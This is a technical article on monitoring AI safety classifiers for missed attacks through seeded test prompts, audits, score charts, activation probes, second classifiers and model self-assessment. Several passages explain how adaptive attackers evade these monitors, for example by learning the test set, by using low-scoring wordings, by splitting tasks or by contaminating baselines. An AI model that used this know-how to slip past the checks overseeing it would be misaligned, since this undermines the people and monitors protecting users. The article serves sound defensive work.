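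New classifier versions give slow attackers another opening. If releases come monthly and the defender starts a fresh baseline after each one, the frozen baseline is effectively a rolling one with a one-month window. To avoid this, the defender can store a sample of traffic from the original baseline period and run each new version on it. The defender can then compare old and current traffic under the same classifier, so any remaining difference must come from the traffic.

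## Measuring missed attacks with test prompts and audits

Before approving a new baseline, a defender needs a detection rate that doesn't come from the flag count. To get one, the defender can send known attacks through the classifier and count how many it catches, or label a random sample of passed requests to estimate how many attacks the classifier missed.

### Seeded test prompts

Seeded test prompts are requests known to be harmful that the defender sends through the live classifier alongside real traffic. The share it flags directly measures its detection rate on those prompts.

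Suppose the defender draws 500 prompts a day at random from a large private collection, and the classifier normally catches 90% of them. The daily result has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or 1.3 percentage points, so the lower three-sigma limit is about 86%. If the detection rate falls to 85%, the daily result falls below that limit on about three days in four. If the rate falls only to 88%, a Shewhart chart takes about 13 days to trigger an alarm and a CUSUM takes about six.

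If the classifier failed completely, test prompts would reveal it in about 15 minutes. At 500 prompts a day, that is enough time for five misses in a row, which a working classifier would produce only about once in 220 days. The CUSUM of daily flags took a week to detect the same failure.

The defender can instead send the same 500 prompts every day. If the classifier always gives the same verdict on the same input, the result has no random variation, so even one changed verdict means that the system has changed. A fixed set of prompts is ideal for comparing two releases, but it covers fewer attacks than drawing new ones each day.

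Results by topic are also useful because they make a failure on one topic easier to see. For example, a test set might have ten topics of 50 prompts each, with the classifier catching 90% of the prompts in every topic. If the classifier stops recognising one topic, its overall detection rate falls to 81%, while its rate for that topic falls to zero.

### Test images at airports

Airports have long tested baggage screeners in a similar way. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The target was to insert an image into 2.9% of bags.

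The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the inserted images also did better in the covert tests. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for inserted images. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who finds 90% of inserted images probably won't find 90% of real threats. Inserted-image results are therefore more useful for comparing screeners or following changes over time than for estimating how many real threats get through.

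Scores on the inserted images rose over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images, since the airport replaced as few as 10% of them a year. The data couldn't separate the two explanations.

Some inserted images also look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 images. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an unnatural angle to the other items, which made it easier to find. The researchers estimate that without these flaws the miss rate at the airport would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%, so the flaws make screeners look slightly better than they are.

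A safety classifier learns test prompts if someone includes them in its training data, but not from being tested on them. Including them is an easy mistake because confirmed attacks also make good training examples. The measured detection rate then rises even if the classifier is no better at catching other attacks.

### Building, refreshing and hiding the set

Good sources of test prompts include confirmed attacks on the service, the company's own attack exercises and newly published attack methods. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of test images that represents the items screeners need to find. Similarly, a classifier's test prompts should cover every topic and language in the policy and include long conversations as well as single requests. The defender should set the test prompts aside before training begins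 and keep close variants of them out of the training data.

The set also needs some difficult prompts. If the classifier easily catches every prompt in the set, its detection rate on harder attacks can fall a long way before the test result changes. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

Attack methods change quickly, so replacing 10% of the test prompts a year is probably too slow. But adding new prompts can make an unchanged classifier appear to get worse. If the defender replaces 100 of the 500 prompts with harder ones that the classifier catches 70% of the time, the overall catch rate drops from 90% to 86%. The defender can avoid this confusion by running the old and new sets together for a few weeks and setting a separate baseline for the new set.

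Test prompts should reach the classifier by the same routes as customers' requests, at varied times and from ordinary-looking accounts. If they all come from one internal account, they can't reveal that the classifier has stopped running for a particular customer. The defender also needs a private record of which requests were tests, so that the flag chart can leave out the about 450 flags a day that the tests would otherwise add.

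The test set contains only attacks that someone at the company already knows about, however well the defender builds it. It can reveal faults in the classifier and show when the classifier stops detecting known methods. If an attacker invents a new method, the test result stays at 90% even if the classifier misses it.

### Auditing what passed

To find unknown attack methods, the defender has to examine requests that the classifier passed. Social media companies have faced the same problem. By 2021, more than 97% of the hate speech Facebook removed was found by its systems before any user reported it, up from 23.6% when the company began publishing the figure. But Facebook (2021) acknowledged that this figure didn't show what the company was missing.

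Facebook therefore preferred to measure prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content. It samples content that people saw, whether or not anyone had detected or reported it, and labels the sample (Facebook, 2019). YouTube's version, the Violative View Rate, also comes from reviewers' decisions on a sample of views, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. Unlike a count of removals, both measures include content that the companies' systems missed.

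A defender can estimate how many attacks a safety classifier misses by labeling a sample of the requests it passed. In the simplest audit, every passed request has the same chance of selection. If none of the n labeled requests is an attack, the defender can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than 3/n of passed requests. This is called the rule of three, and it works because a rate of 3/n would produce a sample with no attacks only about 5% of the time.

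| Clean labels | Upper limit on missed attacks per million passed requests |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 300 |
| 30,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 10 |

In the running example, 10 attacks pass per million requests, so the defender would need about 300,000 clean labels to establish that rate as an upper limit. At 1,000 labels a day, this would take ten months. The sample probably wouldn't be clean either, because at a true rate of 10 per million it would contain three missed attacks on average. Even 30,000 clean labels could barely rule out a total failure, which would let through 100 attacks a day.

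Estimating how many attacks are missed takes far more labels than putting an upper limit on the number. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes YouTube's sampling methods and says that an estimate accurate to within 20% needs roughly 100 positive labels. At 10 missed attacks per million requests, finding 100 would mean labelling ten million requests, or all the traffic for ten days.

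Platforms publish much higher rates. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts violent and graphic content at 0.20% to 0.21% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026, about 200 times the rate of missed attacks in the running example.

Some of Facebook's policies involve violations as rare as one in 100,000. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) reports that the company had about 1,000 labels per policy a day, and that on many days none was positive. Facebook therefore reported an upper limit for these policies instead of a best estimate. It could pool labels from up to 30 days, but a longer window would have hidden sharp rises.

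Torabi and colleagues also warn against bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the labelled data. If the data contain no violations, none of the resamples do either, so the method wrongly gives a rate of zero with no uncertainty.

### Sampling by score

Most classifiers give each request a score and flag those above a threshold. If missed attacks tend to score just below the threshold, the defender can find more of them by sampling the higher-scoring unflagged requests more heavily. To correct for the uneven sampling, the defender gives more weight to missed attacks that had a lower chance of selection.

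The next table shows an invented month in the running example. About 29.85 million requests passed, including 300 attacks. The defender divides the requests into three bands by score and labels 300,000 of them, an average of 10,000 a day.

| Score band | Passed requests | Labels | Missed attacks found | Each counts as | Estimated missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 150,000 | 60,000 | 96 | 2.5 | 240 |
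| Middle | 1,350,000 | 90,000 | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| Low | 28,350,000 | 150,000 | 0 | 189 | 0 |
| Total | 29,850,000 | 300,000 | 100 | | 300 |

A sample of the same size without bands would contain about three missed attacks. If the three bands actually hold 240, 54 and 6 missed attacks, the banded estimate has a standard error of about 47, compared with 172 without bands.

The defender can then calculate the detection rate. If reviewers confirm that 2,700 of that month's flags were real attacks, and the classifier missed another 300, the rate is 2,700 / (2,700 + 300), or 90%.

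This method is stratified sampling. Importance sampling uses the same idea without bands, calculating each request's selection chance from its score. Liu shows that the best sampling density is proportional to the square root of the chance that an item violates the policy. If attacks are 100 times as common in one group of requests as in another, the defender should sample the first group ten times as densely.

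Pinterest's system bases an item's chance of selection on its views multiplied by its risk score, with a small minimum so that every item has some chance. Dobi and colleagues report that adding the score produced 6 to 11 times as many positive labels for the same effort. In their simulation, moderate weighting by score narrowed the margin of error by 46%, but much stronger weighting made the margin 2.9 times wider than moderate weighting.

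Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine the two methods. On a set of medical records, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores were a poor guide to errors, while the combination did 1.65 times as well. The combination usually, but not always, helped across the six datasets tested. The rarest errors in those datasets affected 0.44% of items, which is hundreds of times the rate of missed attacks in the running example, and no attacker was trying to cause them.

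### Confident misses

A confident miss is an attack that the classifier gives a very low score. Sampling by score is bad at finding these attacks because it selects few of the lowest-scoring requests for labeling.

In the table, the low band adds nothing to the estimate because none of its labels was positive. But by the rule of three, 150,000 clean labels from 28.35 million requests are consistent with as many as 567 missed attacks. If there were that many, the detection rate would be about 76% instead of 90%. The usual standard error, about 35 for this sample, doesn't reflect this risk because the formula assigns no uncertainty to a band with no positive labels. Liu describes the same problem at YouTube.

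An attacker who finds wordings that score low makes the problem worse. If all 300 missed attacks were in the low band, the sample would contain only one or two of them on average and would have a 20% chance of containing none. The estimate would be less accurate than one from a simple random sample of the same size.

Liu expected bad actors to shift towards content that classifiers score low, and suggested calculating the sampling rates from recent data. The defender can also draw between 10% and 50% of the sample without using the scores.

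YouTube updates its sampling every day using results from the previous 90 days. Barnett (2021) argues in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, an assessment commissioned by Google, that this protects the estimate if violations move into low-scoring videos. He also suggests that 30 days might be more informative when rates are changing quickly. The protection works only if the sample includes enough of those violations to reveal the move. YouTube's rate was about 0.18% when Barnett wrote, so its samples contained far more violations than an audit of rare attacks would.

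### Errors in the labels

Language models have made large audits affordable. Dobi and colleagues' system labels more than a million items a day, so collecting 300,000 labels is now feasible. At this scale, the main difficulty is label accuracy.

Suppose 10 in every million passed requests are attacks, and a model labels 300,000 randomly chosen passed requests. The model detects 90% of attacks and wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless requests as attacks. It will label about 303 requests as attacks, of which about 300 are harmless. The Rogan–Gladen correction can in principle remove this bias, using the model's detection rate and false-positive rate. With the exact rates, it gives the correct figure of 10 missed attacks per million. If the defender estimates the false-positive rate as 0.09% instead of 0.1%, it gives 121 per million.

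*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual way to measure the two error rates, which is to compare the model's labels with human labels on a calibration set. But on a set of 10,000 harmless requests, the model would produce about ten false positives, give or take three. An error of three would change the estimate by more than 300 missed attacks per million.

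*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, found that the correction becomes meaningless when only about one report in a thousand is a true case. It therefore applied the correction only within a group of reports where true cases were about a thousand times more common.

A defender can do something similar by having people check every request that the model labels as an attack. Reviewing 303 requests is manageable and removes nearly all the false positives. The defender then divides the number of confirmed attacks by the model's detection rate to estimate the total, including attacks the model missed.

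This still requires a reasonably good labelling model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction divides by the difference between the labeller's detection rate and its false-positive rate, so it becomes unstable when the labeller is weak and that difference is close to zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language model that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the types of defect. When such a checker reports nothing, no formula can recover the true rate. An audit has the same problem if the labelling model misses the same attacks as the classifier.

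Changes in labelling can also look like changes in the traffic. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes an apparent rise in the measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, to changes in reviewer training and procedures. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, stricter rules on gambling content slightly raised YouTube's Violative View Rate in 2025. After any such change, the defender should relabel some stored requests to see how much of the difference comes from the labels.

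### Estimating a model's own rare failures

AI researchers have recently found ways to estimate, with far fewer labels, how often a model gives a very rare harmful or faulty response to a particular prompt. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) start with a model that safety training has made less likely to fail. They reverse the effect of that training and keep pushing in the same direction until failures are common, then measure the failure rate and use it to calculate the original model's rate. With about 1,000 labelled responses, they could estimate rates as low as one in 100,000, which might otherwise take hundreds of thousands of responses. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement.

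*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used importance sampling to get reliable estimates from a tenth as many responses as direct sampling needed. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) used only the original model and repeatedly shifted sampling towards partly written responses that seemed more likely to end in failure.

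Altered sampling has a problem similar to confident misses. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that an estimate can collapse if the altered sampling rarely produces some of the original model's failure modes.

These methods depend on controlling the model that produces the responses. A defender doesn't control the attackers who write the requests, so the methods can't estimate how many attacks are in live traffic. They can still estimate how often the main model gives a harmful answer to an attack that the classifier missed.

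### What an adaptive attacker can hide

An attacker can't change the test-prompt result by pacing requests, adding harmless ones or using more accounts, because the calculation doesn't include the attacker's traffic. But an attacker who knows the test prompts, perhaps from a leak or a public benchmark, can choose methods they don't cover. A malicious insider could also train the classifier to catch the test prompts while missing similar attacks.

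Covert tests like those used at airports are a useful check on the test set. People who haven't seen the test set write new attacks and send them through ordinary customer accounts. If the classifier catches 90% of the test prompts but only 79% of 200 new attacks, the gap is nearly four standard errors, and the test set overstates how well the classifier catches attacks.

A random audit is harder to evade because the attacker can't know which requests the defender will select. The attacker can still send fewer requests, or make each one look harmless to both the labeller and the classifier, for instance by splitting a harmful task into parts. Auditing whole conversations or accounts makes splitting less effective.

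The next table compares the three measurements. It assumes 500 test prompts and 10,000 audit labels a day, with the score-weighted audit divided among the bands as in the earlier example. It also assumes the labeller recognises every attack.

| Extra attacks that pass each day | Test prompts | Simple random audit | Score-weighted audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, by a known method that makes up a tenth of the test set | Result falls to 81% | 10 found a day | 5 to 330 found a day, depending on scores |
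| 1,000, by a new method with high scores | No change | 10 found a day | About 330 found a day |
| 1,000, by a new method with low scores | No change | 10 found a day | About 5 found a day |
| 10, by a new method with high scores | No change | One found every 10 days | About 4 found a day |
| 10, by a new method with low scores | No change | One found every 10 days | One found every 19 days |

Either audit would expose an attacker who gets 1,000 requests through every day. An attacker who needs only ten a day and whose method produces low scores could make about 100 successful requests before the simple audit found one, and about 190 before the score-weighted audit did. Even one confirmed example is still useful, because the defender can search stored traffic for similar requests and add the method to the test set.

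## Monitoring classifier scores and internal signals

Test prompts cover only known attacks, and an audit labels only a small part of the traffic. A defender can also chart a second signal computed for every request, including those the classifier allowed. The classifier's own score takes the least extra computation. Other signals come from the classifier's internal activations, a second classifier, or asking the main model to assess the conversation afterward.

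### Charting the scores

A flag shows only that a score was above the threshold. If attacks that used to score 0.9 begin to score 0.4, the flags disappear, but the scores are still unusual because most harmless requests score close to zero.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test is a common way to detect a change in the distribution of scores. It compares recent scores with a reference set. For every possible score, it computes the share of each set at or below that score. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares, and the monitor raises an alarm when the statistic exceeds a limit.

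Leong tested a KS monitor on four safety classifiers, in 800 runs. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or real jailbreaks from public collections. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200. It raised an alarm at some point in every run, but in 106 runs it also raised one before the change or on a matching stream with no change. Leong counts the other 694 runs, or 86.8%, as valid detections. With the 100-score window, the average delay was 40 prompts.

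In these runs, the new prompts, most of them harmful, completely replaced the harmless ones. When Leong simulated attacks mixed into ordinary traffic, the KS monitor detected at least 80% of cases only once attacks made up 20% of requests. A CUSUM of the scores reached that detection rate at 4%, which is still 400 times the attack prevalence in the running example.

The KS test isn't much better at detecting rare attacks. If attacks replace a share ε of the traffic, the difference between the two sets can't exceed ε except through random variation. With n recent scores and a perfectly known reference, a limit of about 1.82/√n gives one false alarm in 370 tests. The next table shows how many requests it takes for the largest possible difference to reach that limit.

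| Extra attacks, as a share of traffic | Requests needed, at best | Time at one million requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 250 | 22 seconds |
| 1% | 33,000 | 48 minutes |
| 0.1% | 3.3 million | 3 days |
| 0.01% | 330 million | 11 months |

Counting the requests that score just below the threshold works better for rare attacks. In the audit example, this high-score band contained 5,000 passed requests a day. If an attacker got 1,000 extra requests through with scores in that band, the count would rise by 14 standard deviations, or by six with 3% variation between days. The count would not change if those requests scored below the band.

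Score charts are also sensitive to changes in harmless traffic. Leong built a mixture of 3,768 prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations, and scored it with DeBERTa, a small classifier. The KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, then fell to 2.6% after Leong reset the limits using similar traffic. The CUSUM raised false alarms almost constantly in one run and hardly changed in another, so its 4% figure may not hold on real traffic. Leong recommends a rolling reference for long deployments, but slow attackers can shift it.

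A more basic problem is that the scores come from the same classifier the attacker is trying to fool. Leong took 22 attacks that had fooled DeBERTa and streamed them through several classifiers. Most scored about 0.01 on DeBERTa, like harmless prompts, and its score monitor detected them in only 2 of 40 runs. Llama Guard 3 gave the same attacks high scores, and its monitor detected them in 14 of 40 runs. These rates are rough because they come from only 22 examples, but they suggest that a score chart is least useful when an attack has fooled the classifier completely.

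### Estimating which verdicts are wrong

Sandoval and Topcu train a probe, a small statistical model that uses the classifier's internal activations to estimate the probability that a verdict is wrong under the company's written policy. The activations are the thousands of numbers the classifier computes on the way to a verdict. Many safety classifiers are language models with extra training, and their activations may still represent features of a request that their verdicts ignore. The probe needs labelled examples only for training.

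Using separate probes for passed and blocked items worked better than using a single shared probe in all 60 comparisons. The probes are separate because a pass can be wrong only if the item was harmful, and a block only if it was harmless.

The probes can also correct the classifier. Sandoval and Topcu reversed every verdict that was probably wrong according to the probes. This caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items the classifier had missed, depending on the classifier and dataset, and changed the share of harmless items blocked by between −5 and +7 percentage points.

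A probe given only the classifier's score did much worse. For Llama Guard 3, it caught 22% of the missed items on one dataset and 10% on the other, while the probe given activations caught 70% and 35%. Activations therefore contain information about confident misses that the score lacks. A defender could also use the probe's estimate instead of the score to sample passed requests for audits, though Sandoval and Topcu didn't test this.

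For monitoring, they count the verdicts whose estimated chance of being correct is below 50%, and do the same for 95%. They keep separate counts for passed and blocked traffic and run a CUSUM on each of the four counts. They tested the monitor on recorded traffic screened by Llama Guard 3, with ten simulated attack campaigns. Each campaign consisted of one category of content, such as fraud or disinformation, that was absent from the probes' training data. After 2,000 ordinary items, the campaign's share of traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000 items. They ran each campaign ten times and compared the monitor with a KS test on the classifier's scores.

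| | Probe monitor | KS test on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign runs detected | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Median attack share at the first alarm | 11.5% | 13.4% |
| Campaign items sent by then | about 420 | about 570 |
| False alarms in quiet runs | 14 of 90 | 0 of 90 |

The first alarm always came from passed traffic. In 20 further runs, Sandoval and Topcu added harmless items that the classifier wrongly blocked, and the first alarm then always came from blocked traffic. The monitor can therefore show whether the classifier is missing more attacks or blocking more harmless requests, which the total flag rate cannot.

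The probe monitor raised its alarms earlier than the score monitor, but it also had more false alarms, and a lower limit for the KS test would have made that test faster too. The comparison therefore doesn't show that probes detect attacks sooner than scores. A third monitor, which counted low-confidence scores, raised an alarm in all 90 quiet runs because these scores were slightly more common in the quiet traffic (7.3%) than in its baseline (6.1%).

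An attack share of 11.5% is more than a thousand times the prevalence in the running example. The median alarm came about 7,300 items after the campaign began, and in the running example that many requests would contain less than one attack on average. The false-alarm rate is also high for a busy service. If 14 of every 90 quiet runs of 19,000 items raise an alarm, a service with one million requests a day would have about nine false alarms daily. Higher thresholds would reduce false alarms but delay detection.

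The simulated attackers didn't adapt. Each campaign followed a fixed schedule and used items from a public dataset, and Sandoval and Topcu state that their method does not assume an adversary. The experiment is good evidence that activations can reveal a large influx of unfamiliar harmful content, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they can detect a few attacks a day or an attacker who responds to the monitor.

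### Repairing the monitor after an alarm

After an alarm, Sandoval and Topcu's system tries to repair itself:

1. It records the mix of traffic at the time of the alarm, and the defender labels 300 new items with that mix.
2. It retrains the probes with the new labels.
3. It tests the new probes on another 300 labelled items. It accepts them if the detection rate is at most five percentage points below its level before the campaign, and the share of harmless items blocked is at most five points above.
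4. If they fail, the defender labels 300 more items and the system tries again. After four failed attempts, the defender retrains the classifier itself.

In 100 simulated campaigns, the system accepted new probes in 79 cases, 64 of them on the first attempt. It used a median of 600 labels.

The new probes improved the detection rate in only 44 of the 79 cases. The rate stayed the same in 27 cases and fell in eight. The system accepts any probes that come close enough to the earlier standard, even if they are no better than the ones they replace. The test is also imprecise, because with 300 items the measured detection rate has a standard error of three to seven percentage points, about as large as the five-point tolerance.

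Sandoval and Topcu retrained the classifier in only one case. Its detection rate rose by 6.3 percentage points, but in four of five attempts the retrained classifier blocked too many harmless items until they also retrained the probe. A larger test later showed that the old classifier with a retrained probe would also have passed, so the experiment doesn't show that retraining the classifier was necessary.

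The loop also depends on attacks being common. At an attack share of 11.5%, a random sample of 300 labeled items includes about 35 from the campaign. In the running example, a sample of that size would include 0.03 attacks on average, so the defender would have to find attacks some other way before retraining.

Sandoval and Topcu also ran five sequences of different campaigns on the same system. After each successful repair, they added that campaign's content to the reference traffic, in the proportion at which it had triggered the alarm, and recalibrated the monitor. The system completed 12 repairs in total. Three sequences ended when a repair failed, and the other two ended when a new campaign raised no alarm.

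The two undetected campaigns were fraud and a category called material harm. Fraud came after four repairs, when attack content made up 54% of the reference traffic, and material harm came after three, when it made up 42%. Both had raised alarms in all ten runs when the monitor's reference was clean. This is the contaminated baseline problem again, but this time the defender's own repairs caused the contamination. Without an alarm there was no audit, so the system had no labels to show whether either campaign did any harm.

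Other researchers update the classifier more readily. Sandoval and Topcu cite *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), in which Piet, Huang and colleagues have detectors train on their own labels as jailbreaks change. They also cite *DriftGuard* (2026), in which Xin, Cai and colleagues monitor a content moderation model for drift and update its weights. Training on a detector's own labels saves human effort, but if the detector confidently passes a new kind of attack, it will label that attack harmless and then train on the wrong label. The defender therefore still needs some labels from people or from an independent model.

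### Disagreement between two classifiers

An attack designed to fool one classifier may not fool another, so a large difference between their scores can indicate an attack. Leong tested this with an automated method that altered 100 harmful prompts until they fooled DeBERTa, and 49 of the altered prompts passed.

Llama Guard's scores differed from DeBERTa's by enough to trigger a warning on 37 of the 49 prompts (76%). Text-Moderation, which has the same architecture as DeBERTa, caught 46, and using both caught 48. When Leong added random text of the same length instead, disagreement with Llama Guard triggered a warning on only six of 49 prompts, so the signal wasn't simply a reaction to strange text.

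These results probably overstate what disagreement would catch in practice. The alterations exploited weaknesses specific to DeBERTa, but both classifiers may pass a harmful task described in innocent-sounding terms. Leong also found that attackers who know about the second classifier can sometimes fool both.

The classifiers can agree because both caught an attack or because both missed it. In another test, Leong gave two language models 50 harmful prompts that both usually recognised as harmful, and disagreement flagged only one. Leaving the others unflagged does no harm when both models would block them, but it means the number of disagreements is not an estimate of the number of attacks.

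False alarms are a bigger problem on a busy service. Leong set the limit so that 5% of clean inputs would exceed it, which would mean about 50,000 disagreements a day in the running example. GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose language model, was more precise. It recognised 41 of the 49 attacks that had fooled DeBERTa and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts, which would be about 7,000 a day. In Leong's measurements, it cost 1.7 cents per 1,000 short queries, or about $17 a day for a million. A typical reply took two thirds of a second, too slow for a system like Uber's to wait for but fast enough for monitoring after the response.

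A second model can also fail unnoticed. With replies limited to 16 tokens (short pieces of text), the reasoning models o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no valid score in 100 attempts each, because they used up the limit on hidden reasoning. Leong's software had recorded each empty reply as a default score. A defender should record empty replies as failures and chart their number.

### A model's assessment of its own conversations

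In October 2026 Anthropic described a way to get a second judgement without running a second model. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain that the system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence explanation.

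Monitoring internal signals takes little extra computation because the model has just processed the conversation and the results are still in memory. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, puts the extra computation at less than 2% and says some separate safety models use nearly a quarter of a system's computing power.

Zhang and colleagues compared the self-assessments with the verdicts of a stronger classifier. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement between two models, so they can't show how many attacks both missed.

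Self-assessment improves as models become more capable. 凤凰网 reports that, at the same false-positive rate, the smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96%. In another test, Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, and the model still caught almost as many violations of the missing type as it did when trained on them. If that holds more widely, self-assessment could help detect new kinds of misuse, which a set of test prompts can't cover.

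If misuse were as rare as in the running example, most flags would be false at a false-positive rate of 1%. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic therefore groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to its safety team. A customer with 1,000 harmless conversations a day would normally have about ten false flags. If 50 harmful conversations were added and self-assessment caught 78% of them, the count would rise by 39, or 12 standard deviations.

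Zhang and colleagues say that since June 2026 self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. 凤凰网 describes one API customer with more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and a group that used Claude Code to automate investment scams. These cases are stronger evidence than a simulation because the misuse was real and other defences had missed it. But a single customer with 100,000 violations is an easy case for any method that groups flags by customer, and the discoveries don't show how much misuse self-assessment missed.

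Anthropic uses self-assessment for monitoring after the response, not to block requests. 凤凰网 reports that, as a live filter, it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see which wording was blocked and try another. Silently flagging requests, using any of the signals in this section, avoids giving attackers this feedback, since they can't tell which of the requests that passed have raised suspicion. The company loses some of that secrecy when it bans an account.

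O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that self-assessment relies on the same model that may have just been persuaded to help. A small separate classifier understands less of the context, but the argument that misled the main model may not affect it. The objection is reasonable, and overall agreement between self-assessment and another classifier doesn't resolve it, because most conversations contain no such persuasion. O’Shei suggests keeping both self-assessment and independent controls, which seems sensible because self-assessment adds little overhead.

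### Which signals respond to missed attacks

The next table uses the error rates from these studies to estimate roughly how many standard deviations the daily count from each second judgement would move in the running example. It assumes that the signals detect missed attacks at the same rate as the attacks in the studies, and that false positives are independent.

| Daily count | False positives on a normal day | 1,000 extra attacks pass | Detection fails completely |
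|---|---|---|---|
| Flags from the classifier | 5,000 | 0 | −1.3 |
| Large disagreements with Llama Guard | 50,000 | +3.5 | +0.3 |
| Passed requests flagged by self-assessment | 10,000 | +7.9 | +0.7 |
| Passed requests flagged by GPT-4o mini | 7,000 | +10 | +0.9 |

The counts from all three second judgements rise with the 1,000 missed attacks that leave the flag chart unchanged. But if their false positives vary by 3% from day to day, the increases shrink to 0.5, 2.5 and 3.7 standard deviations. None of the counts would reliably reveal a total failure on the first day, because that adds only 90 missed attacks. To do so, a second judgement that catches 78% of them would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, even with independent errors. Seeded test prompts can reveal the same failure within minutes.

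A defender's choice also depends on how much access they have to the classifier and the main model.

| Signal | Response to missed attacks | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | None | The classifier's verdicts |
| Classifier scores | Only if the attacks score differently from harmless requests | The score for every request |
| Probes on activations | Yes, if the activations still differ from those of correctly passed requests | The classifier's internal state, which usually means hosting it, and labelled examples |
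| Second classifier | Yes, unless it misses the same attacks | The text of every request, and computing power for another model |
| Self-assessment | Yes, unless the attack also misleads the model's assessment | The ability to add an instruction after each response, and ideally to train the model |

For a company that rents both its main model and its classifier, a second classifier is usually the most practical choice. The company can start by running it on a random sample of passed requests, which costs less and shows how many false positives to expect. A company that hosts its own classifier can add probes with little extra computation, but it still has to label examples under its own policy.

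## Deciding what an alarm means and what to do

Each chart a defender adds gives them another chance to catch an attack but also produces false alarms. It helps to estimate how likely an alarm is to be real before investigating it.

### How often an alarm is real

Suppose an attack campaign begins every 100 days and a chart has a 20% chance of detecting it. The chart then gives a real alarm every 500 days on average, and with three-sigma limits it also gives a false one every 370 days. The probability that an alarm is real is

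(1/500) / (1/500 + 1/370) ≈ 43%

Now suppose the defender runs 200 charts for different customers, topics and account ages, and this raises the chance of detecting a campaign to 80%. The defender catches four times as many campaigns as with the single chart, but staff have to work through 197 false alarms a year to find three real ones. Only 1.5% of alarms are real, which is the same base-rate problem that affects single flags.

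Checking one chart more often has a similar effect. The standards body ASTM gives the example of a measurement taken every four minutes, or 360 times a day. If each measurement has a one in 370 chance of causing a false alarm, there will be about one false alarm a day.

The next table compares some remedies, assuming that each campaign affects one group and has a single day on which a chart might detect it.

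| Set-up | False alarms a year | Campaigns detected a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chart | 1 | 0.7 | 43% |
| 200 charts | 197 | 2.9 | 1.5% |
| 200 charts with limits at 4.35 standard deviations | 1 | 1.1 | 53% |
| 200 charts, each confirmed by an independent second signal | 0.5 | 2.3 | 81% |
| The same, but the second signal repeats 10% of false alarms | 20 | 2.3 | 11% |

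Wider limits make false alarms rarer on each chart, but here they lose more than half of the detections. The loss is smaller for a CUSUM if the attack lasts. Raising its threshold from 5 to about 10.3 makes false alarms 200 times rarer. The average time to detect a lasting shift of two standard deviations increases only from about four days to seven.

A second signal works much better, but only if it is independent. A news story can raise both the flag count and the number of disagreements with a second classifier, and the last row shows how much even a little overlap reduces the benefit. Alarms on the topic, language and account-age charts may also come from the same few hundred flags, so the team should treat them as one event, not three confirmations.

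Security teams use a looser version called risk-based alerting. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), this method adds up risk from several signals for each account or other entity and alerts an analyst only when the total passes a threshold. But a defender should not require confirmation for every alarm, because a sharp fall in the test-prompt result deserves attention even if no other signal moves.

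### Controlling false discoveries over time

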